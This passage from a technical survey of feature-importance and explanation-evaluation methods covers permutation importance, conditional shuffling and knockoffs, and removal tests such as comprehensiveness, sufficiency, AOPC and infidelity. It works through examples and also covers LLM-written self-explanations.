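Even with a perfect model, we have to decide how to credit information that several features share. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the two extremes. Marginal importance is the improvement in prediction from using a feature alone instead of a constant. Conditional importance is the further improvement from adding the feature when all the others are available. Shapley importance lies between them. It is the improvement from adding the feature, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

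In the duplicate example, the best constant prediction is 0.5, with an error of 1/4, and either feature alone brings the error to 0. Each feature therefore has a marginal importance of 1/4 and a Shapley importance of 1/8, but its conditional importance is 0 because conditional importance misses features that have a substitute. In MATCH on independent features, each feature has a conditional importance of 1/4 but a marginal importance of 0, because marginal importance misses features that matter only in combination.

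Many authors also call ordinary shuffling "marginal" because the new values come from the feature's marginal distribution, which ignores the other features. The name is confusing, since the resulting score is not marginal importance. If a model uses only x1, shuffling gives x2 a score of 0, although x2 alone would predict y perfectly.

Researchers disagree about what ordinary shuffling can detect. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) lists it among the methods for finding features that are individually associated with y, assuming the features are independent, which is usually unrealistic. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that it detects conditional importance, because the best possible model ignores any feature that adds nothing to the rest, and shuffling an ignored feature has no effect. The proof assumes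 that no feature is an exact function of the others. This assumption is necessary because in the duplicate example, x1 adds nothing to x2, but shuffling x1 in the average model still gives it an importance of 1/8.

When features are imperfectly correlated, their conditional importance shrinks gradually as the correlation gets stronger. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows this for a linear model β1x1 + β2x2 + β3x3 in which every feature has a variance of 1 and only x1 and x2 are correlated, with correlation ρ. Once x2 is known, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance of x1 remains, so the total Sobol index of x1 is β1²(1 − ρ²), or 0.19β1² at a correlation of 0.9. If x1 and x2 have weights of 1 and x3 has a weight of 0.5, x1 and x2 each get 0.19 and x3 ranks first with 0.25, even though changing x3 moves the output only half as much as the same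 change in x1 or x2. Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a fault as extrapolation.

Whether it is a fault to discount correlated features depends on the purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* gives the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Someone who wants to know what each measurement contributes that no other does should discount both, but someone who only wants to find useful predictors should not.

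### Four repairs and their assumptions

In *Conditional Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) asked what a score of zero means. An ordinary shuffle leaves the data's structure intact only if the feature is independent of both y and the other features. A feature can therefore score high merely because it is correlated with other features, which is usually of no interest. To remove this possibility, they introduced conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases with the same values of the other features.

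Exact matches are rare when the other features are continuous, so Strobl and colleagues use the forest to define similar cases. For each tree, they take the values where the tree splits the correlated features, extend those splits across the dataset to form a grid, and shuffle only within its cells. They tested this on twelve features, four of which were correlated at 0.9. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. Conditional shuffling gave nearly equal scores to correlated and uncorrelated features with equally large weights, but still somewhat overrated correlated features with small or zero weights.

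That near tie is a sign that the shuffle was only partly conditional. In a linear model with these correlations, the other three features leave only about 13 per cent of the variance of x1 unexplained, so fully conditional shuffling should have cut its score to about 13 per cent of that of an uncorrelated feature with the same weight. The grid was probably too coarse for this. As Zhu and Apley explain, conditioning on many features requires large cells, because small ones would contain too few cases to shuffle, but shuffling within large cells still creates unrealistic combinations.

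Another repair is to shuffle residuals, the differences between a feature's actual and predicted values. To test weight in a medical dataset, one predicts each patient's weight from the other features, shuffles the residuals among the patients and adds them back to the predictions. A tall patient then gets a weight that is plausible for their height. This requires accurate predictions and residuals with the same spread for all patients. If weight varies more among tall people, a short patient may receive a tall patient's residual and end up with an impossible weight.

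Borgonovo and colleagues found such stray points when they shuffled residuals for two features with a correlation of 0.95. To prevent them, they replace each value with the value at the same quantile of a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert the results back. This keeps the new values within the range of the original column. They prove that the altered data follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, that is, if the converted features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

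Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without using y. They match the dependence among the features closely enough that swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs unchanged. Barber and Candès developed them in 2015 to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. Replacing a feature with its knockoff avoids extrapolation, but generating valid knockoffs requires the joint distribution of all the features, which in practice analysts have to estimate. Knockoffs also condition on all the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers other samplers that condition on a group of features the analyst chooses. An empty group gives ordinary permutation importance, and a group containing all the other features gives the conditional version.

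The remaining option is to drop the feature and retrain, which Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. This requires no artificial inputs and no model of how the features depend on one another, but it does require training a new model for each feature, and each new model must be good enough for a fair comparison. In the duplicate example, a model retrained on x2 alone makes no errors, so x1 scores 0, the same as under conditional shuffling. Hooker and Mentch also describe shuffling a feature and then retraining, which makes the feature useless but keeps the number of columns the same.

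These repairs are all meant to measure roughly the same quantity. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proves that, with squared loss and the best possible models, conditional shuffling gives exactly twice the score of dropping and retraining. It uses this result to dispute the common view that the two scores are not comparable because only retraining involves a new model. With real models the ratio may not be exactly two, since retraining can change more than the use of one feature. According to the same paper, the conditional shuffling score of a feature that adds nothing approaches 0 as the dataset grows, if either the predictive model or the model of the feature's distribution is correct.

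Dividing the conditional score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain would undo the shrinkage. For a linear model, this recovers the squared weight, but for an exact duplicate the result is undefined because both quantities are 0.

### How much the restrictions change

Borgonovo and colleagues tested their Gaussian versions of residual shuffling and knockoffs on the ten-feature simulation of Hooker and Mentch, and computed the correct conditional scores from the true formula. Without correlation, x1 scores 0.1667, which is twice the variance of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.9, x1 scores 0.0332, while x3, which has the same weight, stays near 0.17.

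They then trained the three kinds of model on 2,000 cases, repeating the experiment 50 times. At a correlation of 0.9, unrestricted shuffling gave x1 and x2 scores close to 0.1667 for the linear model and the network, and higher scores for the forest. Both restricted methods gave scores close to 0.0332 for the linear model and the network. The forest's scores varied more, and it was also the least accurate model, explaining 85 per cent of the variance in new data, compared with about 99 per cent for the others.

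Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the weights, and by that standard the linear model's unrestricted scores are correct. By the standard of Borgonovo and colleagues, the same scores are five times too high. The linear model extrapolates well here because the true formula is linear, so for this model the whole drop from 0.1667 to 0.0332 comes from measuring something different rather than from correcting extrapolation error.

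Their second experiment, on the Boston housing data (506 entries and 13 features), showed the opposite. A linear regression with all pairwise interaction terms explained about 92 per cent of the variance in house values in test data, but shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its error by about 220. The variance of the house values is about 84, so always predicting the average would have given a much smaller error. Restricting the shuffle with Gaussian residuals reduced the increase in error to 0.72 for zoning, and from about 95 to 0.65 for the crime rate. Gaussian knockoffs reduced the increase for zoning only to 54, so two methods with the same theoretical guarantee can differ widely on real data.

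SHAP, the local method described earlier, had the same difficulty with this regression. For a house valued at 8.8, it attributed 448 to the property tax rate, and one of the predictions used in the calculation was about −1,000.

The random forest was little affected on the housing data, although it was the model with inflated scores in the simulation. A likely reason is that a forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they can't fall outside the range of those outcomes, whereas products of features in a regression can grow without limit. The neural network was in between, with an unrestricted score for highway access about 300 per cent above the restricted one. The harm from extrapolation therefore depends on the model and the data, and comparing restricted and unrestricted scores is a practical way to measure it.

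### Credit for redundant features

Redundancy affects any method that tests one feature at a time, including methods that do not shuffle. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, trained a network on simulated time series in which two features are equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the outcome and six others are noise. They replaced inputs with their training averages and recorded how much accuracy the model lost. The loss from removing both copies is the pair's joint value. They then checked how much of it each method credited to the pair:

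| Correlation of the copies | Removing one input at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

When two inputs are highly correlated, removing them one at a time measures about half of their joint value. At a correlation of 0.20, the results vary too much between runs to distinguish the two methods.

In the duplicate example, losing one copy moves the output half as far as losing both. The score squares that movement, so each copy scores 1/8, a quarter of the pair's 1/2, and the two single scores add up to 1/4, half of the pair's score. For a linear model that weights the two features equally, the credited share at correlation ρ is 1/(1 + ρ), which gives 51, 56 and 83 per cent for the three correlations. The measured shares are close to these in two of the three cases.

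The Shapley figures depend on how the inputs are grouped. When Zhao and colleagues treated each feature's whole history as a single unit, instead of each value at each time step, exact Shapley values assigned the pair 347 per cent of its joint value. Shapley values always add up to the right total over all inputs, but that total does not determine any particular group's share. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features jointly and then retraining, because single-feature scores do not determine the joint score. For example, two independent features under the average rule also score 1/8 each, but shuffling both gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

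Duplicates can also change a ranking. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor an explanation presents as important. Ordinary shuffling violates this requirement. A column scores 1/2 when the model reads it alone, but the column and its duplicate score 1/8 each when the model averages them, so an unrelated feature with a score of 0.2 would move from second place to first. No method can reliably rank the duplicates against each other either, because a model that reads only x1 predicts as well as one that reads only x2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for rankings of collinear features, and shows that it also applies to conditional versions of SHAP when the features have equal effects.

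### The case for unrestricted shuffling

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lending model reads an applicant's sex, and another column duplicates that information. Conditional shuffling gives sex a score of 0 even if the model reads nothing else. Unrestricted shuffling gives the right answer because it changes the sex column and leaves the others alone. The impossible combinations it creates matter less here, because the model's output on them still shows how its formula works.

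*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes the general causal argument that attribution is about how the output changes when someone sets an input to a new value, and that setting one input does not change the others, however strongly they are correlated in the data. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers who take the opposite view for risk management, arguing that unrealistic inputs produce implausibly large attributions.

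Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both sides are right, but for different applications. They compared two versions of Shapley values, one that breaks the dependence between features and one that preserves it. In their first test, they took a model that predicts loan defaults, replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks the dependence. The test favours that version by design, because it also changes features without adjusting the others, but an applicant who corrects one entry on a form does this too.

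The other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here the ranking that preserves dependence found more of the 40 genes, because it also credited genes that the model had dropped. This suits a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who cares more about the disease than about which of several similar genes one model kept.

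Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Conditional shuffling always gives such a feature a score of 0, but it can also give a low score to a feature that the model relies on.

Zhu and Apley propose measuring how much the model uses each feature without extrapolating far. They move a feature by a small step from its actual value, record the change in the output, and accumulate these changes along paths that stay close to the data. In the linear example, this gives x1 its full β1² at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two related measures of their own on the ten-feature simulation. One gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as the weights suggest. The other ranked the features incorrectly, and its results depended on the size of the steps. The approach does not help with duplicated binary features, because the only possible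 step, from 0 to 1, produces a combination that never occurs in the data.

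## Removing features from a single input

Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. To test the explanation of one prediction, such as the rejection of a loan application, researchers remove features from that input and record how the model's output changes. These removal tests don't use the correct answer y, so they work the same way whether the prediction was right or wrong.

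Let s(x) be the score, usually a probability, that the model gives to its predicted class for the input x. The test tracks the score of this class even if the model would predict a different class after the removal. You can delete words from a text, but in a table you have to replace the feature's value, and the choice of replacement can change the result. The worked examples below replace removed features with 0.

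Shanklin and colleagues put eight of these tests into a common form. Each test creates altered versions of the input, compares the model's scores on them with s(x), and combines the comparisons into one number. Each test checks one of three claims: that the output depends on the named features, that those features are enough to support it, or that the attribution numbers predict how much the score will change.

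### Does the output depend on the named features?

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness in 2020 for explanations of text classifiers. If R is the set of named features, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Higher comprehensiveness is better. Suppose the model gives the restaurant review from the first section a 0.90 probability of being positive. If we delete "superb" and "wonderful" and run the model again, the probability falls to 0.65, so the comprehensiveness is 0.25.

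An attribution doesn't name a set, so the tester has to take its top k features, and the result depends on k. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged the drop over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and colleagues developed for image classifiers, goes through the ranking step by step. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the highest-ranked square with random pixel values, then the next one as well, and so on. If dk is the total drop in the score after removing the top k features, then

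AOPC = (d1 + d2 + … + dL) / L

A good ranking produces large drops early and so has a high average. Samek and colleagues also counted the starting point, where the drop is 0, and divided by L + 1. This lowers every score but doesn't change which of two rankings does better.

The deletion curve of Petsiuk and colleagues contains nearly the same information. It plots the model's score as pixels are set to zero in ranked order, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

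The prediction gap on important features (PGI), from a 2022 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, adds random noise to the top k features instead of removing them:

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|

Here x′ is a copy of x with noise in the top k features, and the reported figure is the area under the curve of this quantity against k. PGI uses the absolute change, which matters when a named feature lowers the predicted class's score. If deleting "bland" from a mostly positive review raises the score by 0.1, an explanation that names only "bland" has a comprehensiveness of −0.1. A test based on absolute changes would give it +0.1.

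### Do the named features support the output?

Sufficiency, also from DeYoung and colleagues, keeps the named features and removes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Lower sufficiency values are better, despite the name. If the words "superb wonderful" alone get a score of 0.85, the sufficiency is 0.05. The explanation does very well on sufficiency but less well on comprehensiveness, probably because "delicious" can compensate for the deleted words.

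Subhash and colleagues complain that papers on explanations use one term for different quantities, and sufficiency is an example. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency as the AOPC of the reversed ranking, which removes the lowest-ranked features first. This amounts to averaging the original measure over every possible number of kept features.

For the insertion curve, instead of removing pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image and restore its pixels in ranked order. They measure the area under the rising score, so a larger area is better. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) has the same formula as PGI, but the noise is added to all the features outside the top k, and a small change is better.

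The claim behind PGU, that low-ranked features don't matter, often fails in practice. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested SHAP and LIME on 16 models of Californian house values and 27 models of wine quality. LIME repeatedly alters many features at once and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. On average, changing a feature with an attribution near zero shifted the prediction or the explanation beyond a set tolerance in 26 to 33 per cent of cases. Spieker and colleagues note that the explanation methods may not be at fault. All the features may matter, which a ranking can't show, or the low-ranked ones may matter through interactions.

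### Do the attributions predict the changes?

The numbers in an attribution can also serve as forecasts. If x1 has an attribution of 0.3 and x2 has 0.1, removing both should lower the score by 0.4. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, from 2019, measures the error of such forecasts. Let φj be the attribution of feature j, and let Ij be the amount that a random perturbation I subtracts from that feature. Then

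infidelity = average of (φ1I1 + φ2I2 + … − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

When features equal 1, setting some of them to 0 makes Ij equal to 1 for the removed features and 0 for the rest, so the predicted drop in the score is the sum of the removed features' attributions. If the attributions of x1 and x2 sum to 0.4 but removing both features lowers the score by 0.6, this perturbation contributes a squared error of (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the infidelity, where lower is better.

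Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, is more lenient than infidelity. It draws random sets of n features, removes each set, and computes the correlation between the drop in the score and the sum of the removed features' attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten would make the infidelity much worse but leave this correlation unchanged.

Such a test is informative only if its forecasts cover combinations of features. If every perturbation removes a single feature, the attribution with an infidelity of 0 is the list of drops in the model's output when each feature is removed alone. An explanation method called occlusion produces exactly this list, so it would automatically get the best score. Edin and colleagues cite critics who similarly argue that removal tests in general resemble explanation methods and may only measure how similar two methods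 are.

Real attributions tend to get the order of features right more often than the sizes. In Spieker and colleagues' housing models, changing the top-ranked feature moved the prediction less than changing the bottom-ranked one for only 6 per cent of inputs. But the effects of the top two features were out of proportion to their attributions for 51 per cent of inputs with SHAP and 33 per cent with LIME. For wine quality, the figure was about 70 per cent with both methods.

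### One correct ranking under four rules

At the input x1 = x2 = 1, the average, AND, OR and MATCH all output 1. Take an attribution of 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0 for the eight features that the rules ignore. Its ranking is correct for all four rules, yet its scores vary widely:

| Test | Average | AND | OR | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing x1 or x2 alone | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
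| Drop after removing both (comprehensiveness) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency of the pair (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AOPC over the first two removals | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two features at a time | 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

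The AOPC is the average of the first two rows. For the average rule, it is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. OR and MATCH both get 0.5, even though the removals affect them differently. Under OR, the first removal changes nothing and the second lowers the output to 0. Under MATCH, the first removal makes the features unequal, which lowers the output to 0, and the second makes them equal again, which restores the output.

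The deletion and insertion areas are equal for each rule because x1 and x2 are interchangeable. But a small area is good for deletion and bad for insertion, so the same explanation looks best for AND on the deletion test and worst for AND on the insertion test.

Wrong explanations can also score well on MATCH. An explanation that names x1 and x3 gets a comprehensiveness of 1, because removing them leaves x1 and x2 unequal, while the correct pair, x1 and x2, gets 0. An explanation that names x3 and x4, which the model ignores, gets a perfect sufficiency of 0, because removing everything else sets x1 and x2 to the same value.

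The odd behaviour of MATCH barely affects faithfulness correlation. Ten features form 45 pairs, of which 28 contain neither x1 nor x2, 16 contain one of them, and one contains both. Only that last pair shows that removing x1 and x2 together has no effect, so the correlation remains high at 0.84.

If infidelity is measured with single removals, the attribution with a perfect score for OR is 0 for both features, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. That attribution would mean that the output depends on neither feature. Suppose instead that the perturbations remove x1, x2 or both, equally often. A perfect score then requires φ1 = 0, φ2 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1, which is impossible. Edin and colleagues give this example for a related test, sensitivity-n, which requires such sums to match exactly. With these three perturbations, the lowest infidelity that any attribution can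 reach is 0 for the average, 1/9 for AND and OR, and 4/9 for MATCH, which is I²/9 in each case, where I is the interaction of the rule. Part of the error therefore comes from the form of the explanation, and a method can't remove it by choosing better numbers.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use OR to object to tests that remove features one after another. When both inputs to an OR are active, removing either one first doesn't change the prediction, so the test treats whichever is removed first as useless. This is a fair objection to reading the steps separately, but AOPC still works on OR for comparing rankings of the same model. A ranking that starts with x1 and x3 gets 0 over the first two removals, while the correct ranking gets 0.5, and no ranking scores higher. MATCH is a more serious problem for the test, because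 a ranking that starts with x1 and x3 gets drops of 1 and 1 and an AOPC of 1, twice the score of the correct ranking.

### Comparing scores between models

Researchers often use AOPC to argue that one model has more faithful explanations than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning conferences that compared AOPC scores across models. They argue that such comparisons are invalid because the highest and lowest scores a ranking can reach depend on the model.

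They show this first with two linear models of four binary features, all equal to 1. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In a linear model the weights are the true attributions, so ranking the features by weight is perfect for both. For the first model, removing features in ranked order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which gives an AOPC of 0.75. For the second, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which gives 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

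Interactions can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues compared a model that adds 0.7 if x1 OR x2 is active and 0.3 if x3 OR x4 is active with a model that uses AND in both places. They tried every order of removal, and the AOPC ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst ranking for the AND model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model.

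The same problem occurs with trained language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

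Finding the exact limits means trying all N! orders of N features, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds each order one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model. With B = 5, a text of 100 features took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. For models trained to classify news articles, the limits stabilised only at B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models contain interactions that appear only when several features are removed, but they did not test this.

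They applied the normalisation to twelve language models, five datasets and eight attribution methods. Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of the attribution methods within one model. On the news articles, for example, the rank correlation between ordinary and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for the models and 0.90 for the methods. Ordinary AOPC therefore seems adequate for choosing a method for a given model, although they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

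For the four rules, removing all ten features in the correct order gives the following results:

| Rule | AOPC | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| MATCH | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Normalising solves the problem for the first three rules, where the correct ranking now gets the highest possible score. Under MATCH, the correct ranking gets the lowest possible score. The highest AOPC goes to a ranking that puts x1 first and x2 last, behind eight features that the model ignores, because the output then stays at 0 for nine of the ten steps. Normalising corrects for the range of a test's scores, but it can't help when the test gives a wrong ranking the highest score.

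Spieker and colleagues compare the AOPC of a ranking with that of its reverse. Under the four rules, the difference is 0.8 for the average, AND and OR and 0 for MATCH, so this comparison has the same strength and weakness. In their experiments, SHAP's AOPC scores were 0.73 to 0.88 on the housing data and 0.27 to 0.36 on the wine data. They attribute the gap to the wine data being harder to explain. The findings of Edin and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the wine models have lower limits.

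### When the tests disagree

Even for one model and one input, the tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with the four-feature model from the first section, whose score is 20 when all features are 1. Each of three attributions has a different top two:

| Attribution of x1 to x4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
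|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution scores best on infidelity, computed here by removing one feature at a time, because it exactly matches the drop in the model's score from each removal. The second scores best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness, so any two of these tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model is also an ordinary one, since switching a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers its score. Dividing everything by 20 turns the score into a probability without changing any of the rankings.

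Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because each test exactly computes a different quantity, so better measurement wouldn't bring the results together. Other researchers have taken the disagreements as a sign that the tests are unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use of an explanation should decide which claim to test. Choosing the claim may not always be enough, because MATCH's output clearly depends on x1 and x2, yet the test for dependence gives the pair a score of 0 when removal means setting both to 0.

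Shanklin and colleagues mainly consider the notice sent to rejected loan applicants. The Wells Fargo method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant resets random groups of factors to their values in the approved profile and correlates the fall in risk score with the fraction of the listed factors that are in the group. Groups of d out of m factors have a total weight proportional to 1/(d(m − d)), so very small and very large groups count most.

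In the example from the first section, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the risk score, a missed payment adds 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. Applying the removal tests to three possible notices gives these results:

| Reasons listed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and enquiries | 5.5 | **4** |
| Credit use and missed payment | **7** | 6.5 |
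| Credit history and credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice the bank's method would send does better on sufficiency, while one that includes credit use does better on comprehensiveness. Removing credit use cancels the whole joint effect of 4, but keeping it without the short credit history adds nothing to the score.

The law doesn't settle which notice is right. The official interpretation of the lending rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored, and it forbids leaving out a principal reason. But it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how a factor affected the applicant. One purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications, which in this example favors listing credit use. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who splits joint effects evenly needs to justify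 that choice, but they don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by their individual effects instead. Individual effects run into the OR problem again. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets credit.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can also write its own explanation, for example by listing the words that led it to call a review positive. Removal tests apply here too, because they only need the list of words and the model's score. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, made an early attempt with ChatGPT. They gave it 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify each one, state its confidence between 0 and 1, and rate the importance of every word. The stated confidence served as the score, because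 they had no access to the model's internal probabilities. In one version ChatGPT rated the words before classifying the sentence, and in the other it classified first:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, words first | Sufficiency, words first | Comprehensiveness, class first | Sufficiency, class first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
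| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's own ratings did about as well as LIME, which took around 20 minutes per sentence. But the methods often disagreed about which words mattered, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones. The stated confidence was usually a round number and barely changed when words were removed, which would give every explanation a similar result. Removing a single word left it unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words in the first version and 54.5 per cent in the second. In one enthusiastic review, the confidence only fell from 0.9 to 0.8 after "ever" and "greatest" were removed, and it stayed at 0.8 when only "One of the , movies ." remained. The model may have treated the gaps as typing errors.

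A more recent study avoids this problem by measuring accuracy over many cases instead of the model's confidence in one. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, presents RashomonLLM, a system in which one language-model agent writes rules that explain the data, a second makes predictions from those rules, and a third revises the explanation after seeing the errors. On data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the task was to predict whether a user would click on a live stream. Half of the cases were clicks, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Li measured how many percentage points of accuracy were lost under four kinds of change:

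| Explanation | One top feature removed | All important features removed (comprehensiveness) | Only important features kept (sufficiency, lower is better) | Unimportant features altered (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RashomonLLM | 27.3 | 31.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Permutation importance | 24.4 | 27.1 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Sparse decision tree | 24.0 | 25.8 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Language model prompted once | 20.1 | 23.8 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

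RashomonLLM did best on every measure, and its lead over the single prompt shows that the repeated revision helped. The scores mean something slightly different from DeYoung's, though, because Li defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not the workings of a particular model. Since accuracy depends on y, the results are closer to permutation importance than to a test of one prediction.

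The largest drop, 31.5 points, is also suspicious. No model in the study got more than about 77 per cent of these balanced cases right, so this drop leaves accuracy below 46 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Yet when Li ran the whole system without any click histories, by far the most useful features, it still reached 70.3 per cent. Removing features from an already trained predictor therefore seems to have pushed it towards wrong answers, as well as depriving it of information.

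Li's tests of simplified versions of the system contain another disagreement between measures. The task was to predict which customers would leave a bank, and performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a customer who leaves than to one who stays. Without the agent that revises the explanation, removing a top feature lowered the AUC by 0.0101, and altering unimportant features changed it by 0.0306. With all three agents but only one pass, the figures were 0.0319 and 0.0538. The single-pass version was therefore better at identifying a feature that mattered but worse at identifying features that didn't. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, which recorded the survival of transplant patients.

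## What to put in place of a removed feature

A model needs a value in every input slot, so the calculations above replaced removed features with 0. Other common replacements are the feature's average over the dataset, random noise, a value drawn from the data and, for images, a blurred copy of the pixels. In text, one can replace a word with a mask token (a special symbol that stands for a hidden word) or delete the word and close the gap. The choice can change which explanation gets the best score.

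### One word and four replacements

Suppose a model gives the review "The soup was not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an explanation names "not" as the most important word. Four ways of removing it might give these (invented) results:

| Replacement for "not" | New probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("The soup was bad") | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A mask token | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| A random dictionary word ("The soup was Tuesday bad") | 0.50 | 0.30 |
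| Words that occur in this position in the data | 0.23 on average | 0.57 |

In the last row, a quarter of the draws are "not" and the rest are "very". If "The soup was very bad" has a probability of 0.04, the average is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23.

Deleting the word compares the review with one that makes the opposite claim. Drawing a replacement from the data compares the model's prediction for the review with its average prediction when that word is unknown. The result of using the mask token depends on what the model learned about that token in training, and substituting a random word mostly tests how the model handles nonsense input.

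Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define an absent feature. Its value can be fixed at a reference value, drawn without regard to the other features (as in ordinary shuffling), or drawn from cases that match the features still present (as in conditional shuffling). On real data, analysts can only estimate the distribution for matching draws, so Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, built artificial datasets for which that distribution can be calculated exactly.

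The four rules show how much can depend on this choice. At the input x1 = x2 = 1, removing both features has these effects:

| Replacement | Average | AND | OR | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both drawn at random | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Replacing removed features with random draws partly fixes the test for MATCH. The correct pair, x1 and x2, no longer gets a comprehensiveness of 0, and an explanation that names the ignored features x3 and x4 now gets a sufficiency of 0.5 instead of a perfect 0. But naming x1 and x3 still gives the same comprehensiveness as naming the correct pair, because randomising x1 alone makes both outputs equally likely.

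Replacing both features with their average, 0.5, is worse, because a binary feature never has that value. The formulas 1 − (x1 − x2)² and x1x2 + (1 − x1)(1 − x2) both compute MATCH on all four binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.5, so the drop from an output of 1 is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, even though the models agree on every real input.

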